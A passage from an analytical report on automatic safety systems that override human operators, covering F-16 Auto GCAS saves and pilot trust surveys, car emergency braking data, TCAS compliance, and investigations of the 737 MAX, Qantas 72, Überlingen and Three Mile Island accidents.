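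Both count the Alaska recovery. The pilot became disoriented in cloud and rolled the aircraft partly upside down. The aircraft was diving at about 600 mph when the system took over, and the system finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

They disagree about a flight over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, when a disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet a minute. A warning sounded at 1,540 feet, almost ten seconds from the water at that rate, and the pilot recovered without automatic help. The Safety Center concluded that without the warning, the pilot would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. Even if this is right, the warning rather than the automatic recovery saved the aircraft.

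The third case occurred over the Pacific in 2021. A pilot looking for an opponent in a practice dogfight entered a 42-degree dive at about 800 mph. The system took over at 4,520 feet and recovered the aircraft by 1,730 feet. The aircraft was losing nearly 800 feet a second, so it would probably still have cleared the water if the same recovery had started two seconds later. The pilot might have noticed the dive in those two seconds, but no recording can show whether he or she would have.

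Adding the F-22s to Lockheed Martin's F-16 count gives 13 to 15 aircraft, depending on whose judgement is used. Counting every blackout as a prevented crash would be much less reliable. The Safety Center recorded eight blackouts in fighters and trainers in the 2020 financial year. Only the two in Nevada activated Auto GCAS, yet none of the eight aircraft was damaged.

### Comparing the saves with earlier crashes

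Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s, ten lives and $530 million over the rest of the fleet's life. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports these figures and a plan to install the system on about 640 aircraft. By Lockheed Martin's count, the system has already saved more lives than forecast and nearly as many aircraft.

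But the forecast and the save count measure lives differently. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions, which killed 24 people, or about seven for every ten crashes. The forecast has nearly the same ratio, ten lives to 14 aircraft, so it seems to exclude pilots who would have ejected, while the save count includes everyone on board. At the 1992–2004 ratio, preventing 12 crashes would save eight or nine lives, not 13. The true figure may be higher, because an unconscious pilot can't eject.

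The older crashes also provide a rough check on whether the saves prevented crashes. The 34 collisions amount to 2.6 a year. The system had ten confirmed saves from September 2014 to July 2020, or 1.7 a year. About two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system in 2022, and scaling the save rate up to the whole fleet also gives about 2.6 a year. This suggests that most of the saves would otherwise have been crashes, provided the fleet flew about as much in both periods.

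Checking this requires flight hours. According to Shapiro, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme in 2003 and found no flight hours in the study he had received. He collected them himself, and his findings helped persuade the Air Force to adopt the system. The 2012 account gives the number of collisions but not the flight hours, so it does not provide a collision rate from before the system.

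The missing flight hours could change the conclusion. If each of 640 equipped aircraft flew 250 hours a year, the ten saves by July 2020 would work out to one per 93,000 hours. The earlier collisions would have occurred at the same rate if the whole fleet had flown about 240,000 hours a year. If the fleet had flown twice that much, the later saves would have been twice as frequent per hour as the earlier collisions, so either flying had become more dangerous or some of the saved aircraft would have recovered anyway.

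A proper before-and-after comparison would also count the ground collisions that equipped aircraft still had. Kevin Price, a specialist at the Air Force Research Laboratory and former F-16 pilot, says the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the newer F-16s that received it first. His statement is stronger evidence of a benefit than the save count alone because crashes are hard to overlook, but it includes no rate or comparison group.

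Other changes could also have reduced ground collisions. The upgrade gave pilots a button to start a recovery themselves, so a fall in crashes would not be due to automatic activation alone. Accident numbers can also change a lot without a backup agent, as they did for mid-air collisions. According to Price, the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions, but when he spoke in about 2021 it had lost none since 2016. An automatic system for avoiding other aircraft existed but had not entered service because it lacked a suitable data link. At one loss a year, four years without any would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Changes in training, tactics or the amount of flying may explain the improvement, and they could have affected ground collisions too.

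The published save counts don't include unneeded activations. LeClair and colleagues proposed a limit of one unneeded activation per 1,000 flight hours for light aircraft in cruise. If the F-16 had that rate, the fleet in the example above would have 160 a year, compared with fewer than two saves. Most would probably take up only a few seconds of a pilot's time, but one during an attack or in close formation could do more harm. Lockheed Martin's analysis of F-16 activations could provide the actual number of unneeded ones if the company or the Air Force published it.

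### Crashes that still happened

Fatal ground collisions continued after 2014, but not all of them involved a working system that failed to activate. Some aircraft may not have had the system, and in others it may have been switched off or have lost the data it needed. Older F-16s with analogue flight controls were not due to start receiving it until early 2022.

The first of these crashes happened on 1 December 2014, only months after the system entered service. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how an F-16 returning to base at night descended from 3,000 feet and hit the ground, at 1,680 feet above sea level, 32 seconds later. The pilot manoeuvred during the descent but did not try to stop it until the last second. Investigators blamed the crash on the pilot not recognising the descent, made worse by the pilot's decision to fly 1,000 feet below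 the minimum altitude.

In April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, blacked out during a descending half-loop. According to the Air Force report, he was completely incapacitated for about five seconds and started moving the controls about one second before impact. His blackout resembles those in Nevada, where the system acted before the pilots could. But in their summaries of the 2014 and 2018 crashes, investigators cite the pilots' condition and actions as the causes and don't discuss the backup agent, so neither crash is evidence that a working system failed to act.

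Before a crash in Michigan in December 2020, the pilot was dealing with a loss of GPS tracking and realigning the navigation system when the aircraft entered cloud. He became disoriented and did not recover, according to the U.S. Air Force (2021). Auto GCAS depends on accurate navigation, so this kind of fault could leave a pilot without protection when disorientation is most likely, even in an equipped aircraft.

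Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. In less than 30 seconds, the aircraft lost the navigation system that displays its heading and relation to the horizon, as well as Auto GCAS and other equipment. Investigators could not determine the cause of the electrical failure. One fault removed both the information the pilot needed and the agent meant to protect him if he made a mistake.

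Taiwan's F-16Vs did not have the system when one disappeared off the east coast during a night mission on 6 January 2026. The pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, had reported a computer malfunction that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal. He radioed that he was ejecting. Taipei Times (2026) reported that searchers recovered the flight data recorder in March and that the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash.

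After the crash, Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation of Auto GCAS. Focus Taiwan's *F-16 collision avoidance system to go fully operational in 2028* (2026) says that software updates would begin in July and that the whole fleet should have the system before the end of 2028. Auto GCAS might not have prevented this crash, because the computer failure may also have affected the data it needs. Israel has also ordered the system for its F-16s. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that the installation contract was worth tens of millions of dollars.

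### Crash reductions from automatic emergency braking

Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare those with and without automatic emergency braking. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did this in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-rear Crash Rates* (2017), using police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014. She compared cars that had a collision warning, alone or with automatic braking, with cars of the same models whose buyers had not chosen these options. Low-speed automatic braking was standard on the Volvo S60 and XC60, so she compared those with other luxury midsize cars and SUVs.

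| System | Reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead | Reduction in those crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Automatic braking at low speed | 43% | 45% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

The difference between the first and last rows supports the theory that automatic action prevents more accidents than a warning that depends on the driver. But different car models offered different systems, so the study did not directly test the effect of adding automatic braking to a warning.

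Automatic braking seems to work slightly better in later cars. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, published a study of nearly 100 million vehicles in January 2025. Automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

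The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and depends on conditions. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Cicchino found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. She found no reduction on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the systems may reduce deaths by less than a quarter. The 2025 study found a reduction of only 9 per cent, but it counted a wider group of crashes, including those with cyclists.

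Comparing cars of the same model removes differences in design, but careful drivers may still be more likely to choose the optional system. The 2025 study accounted for differences in how much people drive by comparing how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. This does not fully separate the system's effect from the driver's, because someone who keeps a long gap hits fewer cars but may be hit from behind just as often.

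This method can also hide harm from unneeded braking. Suppose a group of cars without the system hits other cars 100 times and is hit from behind 100 times. With the system, the same group hits other cars 50 times, but sudden braking raises the number of times it is hit from behind to 110. The true reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 50 per cent. The method would estimate it at 55 per cent, because the ratio of the two kinds of crash falls from 1 to 0.45 (50 divided by 110). The extra crashes caused by the system would therefore make the system look more effective.

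Unlike simulations that assume fixed driver behaviour, crash data include any additional crashes that happen because drivers pay less attention when their cars can brake automatically. A study of new cars may still miss habits that drivers develop over several years.

### Braking without cause

Crash studies count collisions, so they leave out unneeded braking that frightens people but causes no collision. The main public record of such braking in the United States is complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, and the investigations and recalls that follow.

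In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update to their driver-assistance software caused a communication fault between two computer chips. The fault could falsely trigger collision warnings or sudden braking. Tesla disabled the affected functions within hours and corrected the fault with another update.

Most complaints are harder to classify. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers said their cars had braked unexpectedly at highway speeds while driver-assistance features were on, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Cruise control software is the primary controller of the car's speed, so some of the braking may have come from ordinary speed control rather than the emergency system, though the driver would feel the same jolt.

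The complaints amount to about one for every 1,200 cars, but this is not the rate of unneeded braking. A single complaint may cover dozens of events, and many drivers never report any. News coverage can also increase complaints without any change in the cars. Some drivers may not have seen the hazard that triggered the brakes, so some reported activations may have been needed.

NHTSA also opened an investigation into Honda's emergency braking system in 2022 and moved it to a more detailed stage in April 2024. By then it covered about 3 million Accords and CR-Vs, and drivers had reported crashes and injuries after their cars braked with nothing in the way. Honda said that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations, in which case these were nuisance activations. A recall in the United States requires a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard, so NHTSA would have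 to show that a threshold set too low makes the car unreasonably dangerous, even if no part has failed.

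## Surveys and interviews with people the agent can overrule

Regulators hear about unneeded braking only from drivers who complain. Surveys and interviews also reach people who are content with a backup agent, and let researchers ask why people leave it on or switch it off. The most detailed ones concern the F-16's Auto GCAS, which pilots can turn off in flight. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides published by ASASI, a society of air-safety investigators, the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite its potential to save lives.

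### The survey of 142 fighter pilots

Two analyses of pilots' attitudes to Auto GCAS each draw on answers from 142 operational Air Force pilots. The first looked for predictors of trust, using an online questionnaire about the pilots' attitudes to the system and various psychological factors. The predictors fell into groups already known from research on other automation: the person's characteristics, what the person has learned about the system, and the situation.

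About 12 per cent of these pilots, or roughly 17, had experienced an activation. The others had to judge the system from training, other pilots' accounts and flights on which it had not intervened. Seventeen pilots are too few to show how an activation affects trust. If about half of them said they trusted the system, the proportion among all pilots who have experienced an activation could be 24 percentage points higher or lower.

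Richardson (2017) did the second analysis, in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, to find out what leads pilots to use the system. According to the technology acceptance model, people find a technology more useful if it is easy to use, and use it more if they find it useful. Richardson estimated these attitudes from the survey answers and calculated how strongly they were related. In the journal version, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), ease of use was moderately related to usefulness, and usefulness was strongly related to use.

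Both analyses almost certainly use the same 142 responses. Richardson's data came from active-duty F-16 pilots shortly after Auto GCAS entered service in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that researchers released a large survey about Auto GCAS and newer forms of autonomy in April 2015. Richardson also belonged to the team that interviewed F-16 pilots in the field. The two analyses therefore don't independently confirm each other.

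The survey's timing may have helped the system's ratings. In February 2015, two months before the survey's release, news reports credited Auto GCAS with its first save, over Syria. Pilots who had never experienced an activation could easily have heard about this save.

The strong link between usefulness and use is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pilots reported their own use. A pilot with a good general opinion of the system may answer both sets of questions favourably. Use could also affect opinion, since a pilot who has left the system on for months without trouble may come to regard it as useful. Records of when each pilot switched the system off would provide a direct test of the link.

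### Why test pilots came to trust it

Between 2012 and 2014, before the system entered service, a team led by the engineer Nhut Ho studied people who had developed and tested it. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, describes the 15 test pilots who took part. They were 14 men and one woman, all born in the United States, with a median of 2.5 years' experience with the system. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews based on their answers. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals.

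Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) reported in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the absence of false alarms mattered most to these pilots. Pilots said that Auto GCAS did not pull up sooner than they would have, which was the purpose of the 1.5-second limit described earlier. They also valued the reliability they had seen in testing. Engineers had designed the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of ground collision that had happened in the past.

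Pilots also trusted the system because its recovery manoeuvre matched their training. A pilot can recognise what the aircraft is doing, which would be harder if a computer chose a different escape each time.

Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with how capable they thought it was. Most had at first trusted it too little for the capability they saw in it. By the end, their trust was only slightly lower than the capability they perceived. The pilots described this remaining scepticism as part of their training. But they had to recall their earlier trust and rated the system's capability themselves, so the graph can't show whether their trust matched the system's measured performance.

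The researchers also asked the pilots for the highest level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Sixty-four per cent chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person. The pilots with the least experience of Auto GCAS gave the lowest answers. Experience may have made the others more accepting, but pilots who liked the system may also have spent longer working on it.

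Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped to develop the system may have been unusually positive about it. Test pilots also know far more about how it works than squadron pilots who first encounter it after a software update. Designers can learn from the test pilots' reasons for trusting the system, but the test pilots' level of trust is a poor predictor of how much pilots across the fleet will trust it.

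### Reputation and rumour

Some test pilots had formed an opinion of the system before they flew with it. They trusted it more because they respected the engineers and managers behind it, and said they would more readily trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. During the study, the researchers also heard gossip that Auto GCAS did not work, though none of the aircraft that had crashed had it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system. The many similar names and abbreviations probably contributed to this confusion, which could distort a survey if respondents rate the wrong system.

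Pilots' opinions of themselves can also affect their answers. Nearly all the test pilots mentioned a colleague who had died by flying a working aircraft into the ground, but several said the system would benefit other pilots without mentioning any benefit to themselves. Some people in the Air Force even believed that such accidents "weed out the weak", so a good pilot would not need the system. Koltai and colleagues warn that this attitude could lead pilots not to use it. A survey that asks only whether Auto GCAS is good for the Air Force could find strong support among pilots who would switch off their own.

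Test pilots also expected younger colleagues, whom they called the "Nintendo" generation, to accept automation more readily than older ones. The study did not compare the two age groups.

Once the system was in service, researchers began a four-year study of operational pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews. Pilots generally received the system well, and the researchers judged their trust appropriate. The pilots kept some scepticism, as the test pilots had, and news of lives saved strengthened their trust.

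The pilots interviewed tended to blame the system's faults on hardware problems. This may explain why they still trusted the system despite those faults, because a pilot who blames a broken part can still believe the threshold is right. It also suggests that erroneous activations may damage trust less than nuisance activations, which recur even when every part is working. The interviews did not test this.

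Pilots also reported that activations did not harm reputations, which the researchers had not expected. A pilot whose aircraft pulls itself up may seem to have needed rescuing, and a system that pulls up unnecessarily may seem unreliable. If the finding holds across the fleet, pilots have one less reason to turn the system off.

### A cue that may encourage lower flying

The F-16's head-up display can show two chevrons, one on each side, when the system detects a possible collision with the ground. The chevrons move towards each other as the danger increases and meet when 1.5 seconds remain, which is when the recovery begins. This shows the pilot how close the aircraft is to the activation threshold.

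Test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate what the system would do. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up before the system does and keep control. But a pilot could also use the display to fly as low as possible without triggering a recovery. Lyons and colleagues point out that the design assumes pilots will fly as they did before they had the system.

Three of the 15 test pilots said that Auto GCAS would change the way pilots fly. Two of them had worked with it for a long time and had been able to watch other pilots use it. One pilot said that he had been more comfortable flying lower with the system. We can't infer a reliable rate for the fleet from three pilots out of 15, but such admissions carry some weight because a pilot has little to gain by confessing to riskier flying. In the first year of field interviews, Ho and colleagues also found that the cue could change how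 operational pilots fly.

Test pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest that operational pilots may not need the chevrons if test pilots have already used them during development to judge how far to trust the system. They also propose a simulator experiment in which only some pilots see the chevrons, to compare how low each group flies.

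If the chevrons do lead pilots to fly lower, the added risk will depend on the quality of the map and navigation data. A pilot who sees the ground and pulls up early has a margin that does not depend on this data. That margin is lost if the pilot waits for the chevrons to close, because the pilot is then relying on the same data as the backup agent, and one error could mislead both.

### Commands that pilots chose not to follow

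Airline pilots can more easily reject a backup system's instructions, because TCAS only issues instructions to climb or descend. In a 1993 questionnaire study by Ciemier and colleagues, cited by Pritchett and Hansman, pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7 per cent of the avoidance manoeuvres TCAS commanded. An earlier study found a similar tendency with ground-proximity warnings.

The pilots said they might ignore a command or turn the commands off when they could see the other aircraft, or knew from the radio what its crew intended to do. TCAS didn't use visual sightings or radio conversations, so these pilots sometimes had better information than the system did.

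Pritchett and Hansman describe other reasons pilots may check a command before following it. Pilots may fear that the system will miss a danger or recommend too weak a manoeuvre, and so may watch the traffic themselves or fly a stronger version of the command. They may also trust their own judgement more than the system's.

The safety lost depends on which commands pilots ignored, and the figure of 24.7 per cent does not show this. Suppose only 90 of 1,000 commands are needed to prevent a collision, and pilots ignore 247. If they can recognise the unneeded ones, they may lose no protection. If they choose at random, they will ignore about 22 of the needed commands, and if they choose badly, they could ignore all 90. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to reconstruct each encounter and work out what would have happened if the pilot had complied.

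Even a well-informed refusal can cause trouble, because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft. If it issues a climb command to one crew and a descend command to the other, and the first crew descends instead, both aircraft descend. The first crew may also have spotted the wrong aircraft. The questionnaire recorded what pilots believed at the time, and they had no sure way of knowing afterwards whether they had been right.

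The figure is also more than 30 years old and covers an early period of TCAS use. Engineers have since changed the system's rules, and pilots have had much more practice with it, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of compliance today.

Refusing one command gives up less protection than switching off an agent that acts by itself. An airline pilot can ignore a command to avoid another aircraft when that aircraft is in plain view, and still follow the next command in cloud. A fighter pilot who turns off Auto GCAS before a low-level exercise loses its protection until it is turned back on, even if the pilot unexpectedly blacks out.

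### Bypassed guards and disabled driver assistance

Factory workers can bypass a protective device by taping down a switch or fitting a spare key to an interlock. In a survey that Germany's accident insurers published in 2006, safety specialists estimated that workers bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time. The specialists were reporting on other people's behaviour. Operators know more about what they do, but have good reason not to admit bypassing a device.

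Saving time is an obvious motive for bypassing a guard. Suppose a worker clears 20 jams in a shift, and each takes two minutes with the guard working but only 30 seconds with it bypassed. The guard then adds half an hour of work per shift, though that worker might never have been injured without it. Telling workers to trust the guard would not save them time, but a designer could remove much of the temptation by adding a slow-speed mode for clearing jams with the guard open.

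For cars, researchers can check the settings instead of asking the driver. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Frontal crash prevention systems were on in 93 per cent of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only about half. Drivers were evidently not rejecting all assistance. A lane system may sound an alert or tug at the wheel several times in an ordinary journey, whereas emergency braking rarely activates.

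These checks at the dealer can miss drivers who regularly turn emergency braking off, because some cars switch it back on at every start. The figures also predate many of the systems now on the road, and a setting does not show why the driver chose it.

The answers can also depend on whether researchers ask the person the agent overrules or that person's employer. In a field study of heavy trucks with collision-avoidance systems, NHTSA sampled 6,000 activations. The most urgent type usually occurred when the driver needed to act, but some other types were less reliable. Fleet safety managers said they would recommend the technology. They see the crash records and repair bills for a whole fleet, while a driver experiences every unneeded alert. A manager's recommendation is therefore poor evidence that drivers would leave the system on, given the choice.

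## Accident and incident investigations

After an accident, investigators can often use flight recorders, control-room records and interviews to establish what a backup agent did second by second. One well-documented accident proves that a failure is possible, even if the designers had ruled it out, but it doesn't show how often that failure occurs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA's review (2020), these engines can make the control column too easy to pull back when the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that monitored the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small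 wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to make the controls feel right rather than to rescue the aircraft, but like a backup agent, it compared a measurement with a threshold and moved a powerful control without the pilots' approval.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

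The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traced the first crash to a sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before. The sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the first flight with this sensor, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. After landing, the crew reported some of the faults, but not that they had used these switches or that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight.

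Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with the same sensor.

| Time after leaving the ground | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 s before | The captain's control column starts to shake, warning of a stall |
| 4 s | The first officer reports that the two airspeed readings disagree |
| 1 min 53 s | The flaps finish retracting, and MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down for about 10 s, from 6.1 to 3.8 units |
| 2 min 1 s | The captain tells the first officer to extend the flaps again |
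| 2 min 4 s | A pilot moves the stabiliser nose-up for 5 s, to 4.7 units |
| 2 min 5 s | The aircraft descends at up to 3,570 feet a minute and loses about 600 feet |

MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so extending them stopped it, but the crew later retracted them. For about six minutes, the captain used a switch on his control column to bring the nose back up. Each time he released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again because the sensor was still giving a false reading. It activated more than 20 times in all. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

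In the first activation, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.3 units, and the pilot's short correction restored only 0.9. Four such cycles would have taken the stabiliser from 6.1 to 0.5 units, close to its nose-down limit.

Boeing had originally limited each stabiliser movement to about 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. Bellamy (2019) reports that Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and that this rating prevented further analysis of how MCAS might fail. Boeing reasoned that pilots could correct the movement or use the cutout switches. The aviation blog post *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019) quotes an international panel of regulators' finding that Boeing also treated repeated erroneous activations as no worse than one, because it assumed that the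 crew would fully correct each of them. But each activation started from wherever the stabiliser already was, so the limit on one movement did not limit the total.

Pilots also had fewer ways to stop MCAS than they might have expected. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column, the natural reaction to a dropping nose, stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back. The cutout switches still worked, but the flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS. The crew of flight 610 started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds. They did not recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself while they dealt with several alerts and frequent radio calls.

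After this crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the crew of flight 302 used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but did not reverse the movement it had already made. The crew could not move the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They then seem to have restored the electrical power, and MCAS activated again.

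Boeing changed how MCAS senses danger, how often it can act and how far it can move the stabiliser:

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Relied on one sensor | Compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch | Acts once, and again only after the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
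| Authority | Moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |

The new comparison would have caught an error of 21 degrees. Like the plant shutdown that needs two sensors to agree, it makes missed activations more likely, because one broken sensor now disables MCAS. This is a worthwhile tradeoff because MCAS matters only in conditions that airliners rarely enter, and tests by Boeing and the FAA confirmed that the aircraft's behaviour in a stall meets the regulations even without MCAS.

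Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert a standard feature. It had previously worked only if the airline bought an optional display, so the Lion Air crews never saw it. The FAA went further and required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including dependence on one sensor. The investigators defined a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Such a list can guide repairs, but it does not show how much of the risk came from each factor.

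The flight the day before the crash shows how easily accident records can omit such failures. If mechanics had replaced the faulty sensor that night, the only record of several erroneous activations might have been a log entry about instruments showing different readings.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the flight computers of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, acted on false data from a faulty unit. The A330 has three of these units, which measure its motion and the surrounding air, so a fault in one should not have this effect. The aircraft suddenly pitched down, throwing people against the ceiling, and pitched down again less than three minutes later. In its final report of 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 119 injured among the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

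One of the units had started sending brief, false spikes in its data. The flight computers normally averaged the angle of attack from two of the three units. If either reading differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the current readings. If a unit kept sending wrong data for more than a second, the computers ignored it for the rest of the flight.

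These rules handled a single short spike and a lasting error, but the designers had not allowed for two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike was too brief for the computers to reject the unit, and the second arrived just as the computers started to use its readings again. A spike of about 50 degrees, averaged with a true reading of about 2, gave 26 degrees. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and lowered the nose. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond.

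MCAS had too few sensors, whereas the A330 had enough but its computers combined their readings badly. Adding a fourth unit would not have helped if the computers had still accepted the new reading without checking it again at the end of the 1.2 seconds. Simulation could have revealed the fault, but only if someone had tested that particular timing. Airbus later redesigned how the computers process these readings.

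The Australian investigators could estimate the rate of this failure because they knew how many hours the aircraft had flown. It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. An estimate based on one event is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. The same kind of unit had produced similar spikes on two other flights, neither of which ended in a dive. Investigators never found out what triggered the spikes.

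### Überlingen

On airliners, the pilots have to carry out the recovery action that the collision-avoidance system TCAS commands. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

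Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The 757's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Under the controller's instructions, the Tupolev would have descended while the 757 stayed level. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A backup agent that coordinates two vehicles can therefore be more dangerous when only one operator obeys it than when neither does.

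The Tupolev's crew did not follow TCAS, but German investigators found in 2004 that the international rules and the operator's and manufacturer's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether to give priority to TCAS or the controller. The controller's equipment did not display TCAS commands, so he did not know which commands the crews had received. He thought he was resolving the conflict, and his instruction would have done so if TCAS had issued no commands.

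Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other in almost the same way. A controller mistakenly told one crew to descend, and its captain did so although TCAS commanded a climb. The other crew descended as TCAS instructed. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The Japanese investigators published their report in the same month as the Überlingen collision, too late to prevent it.

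Regulators afterwards made clear that pilots should follow TCAS if its command conflicts with the controller's instruction, which makes crews more predictable. Engineers also improved TCAS's ability to reverse a command when two aircraft continue to converge because one crew is not complying.

### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode a backup agent that had responded correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut while cooling water escaped through it.

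About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because the system would then lose the cushion of steam that controls its pressure. They concluded that there was too much water, but the reactor was losing water through the valve, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing the remaining water into the tank.

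Within five minutes of the start of the Three Mile Island accident, the operators had stopped one emergency cooling pump and cut back the other. This reduced the flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the presidential commission led by John Kemeny. The leak continued for more than two hours before anyone closed a second valve to stop it, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped from the plant. The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

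The operators saw the cooling as an unneeded activation that was about to cause damage. The panel had given them misleading information about the valve, and their training had prepared them for a different danger. Telling them to trust automation more would therefore have solved only part of the problem. They also needed a reliable indication of the valve's position and a rule for when they could safely reduce the cooling.

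As in Japan, the accident followed an earlier warning. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned colleagues that operators might make the same mistake in worse conditions. The company did not send the plants new instructions before the accident in Pennsylvania.

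The 737 MAX crashes suggest that an override should be easier to use, while Three Mile Island suggests that it should be harder to use. Each conclusion is reasonable for the system involved. The MCAS monitor had false data, and the pilots could see that the aircraft was not about to stall. At Three Mile Island, the monitor measured the falling pressure correctly, and the operators misread another instrument. A designer choosing an override for a new system needs an estimate of how often each kind of mistake will occur, which can't be derived from four accidents.

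### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

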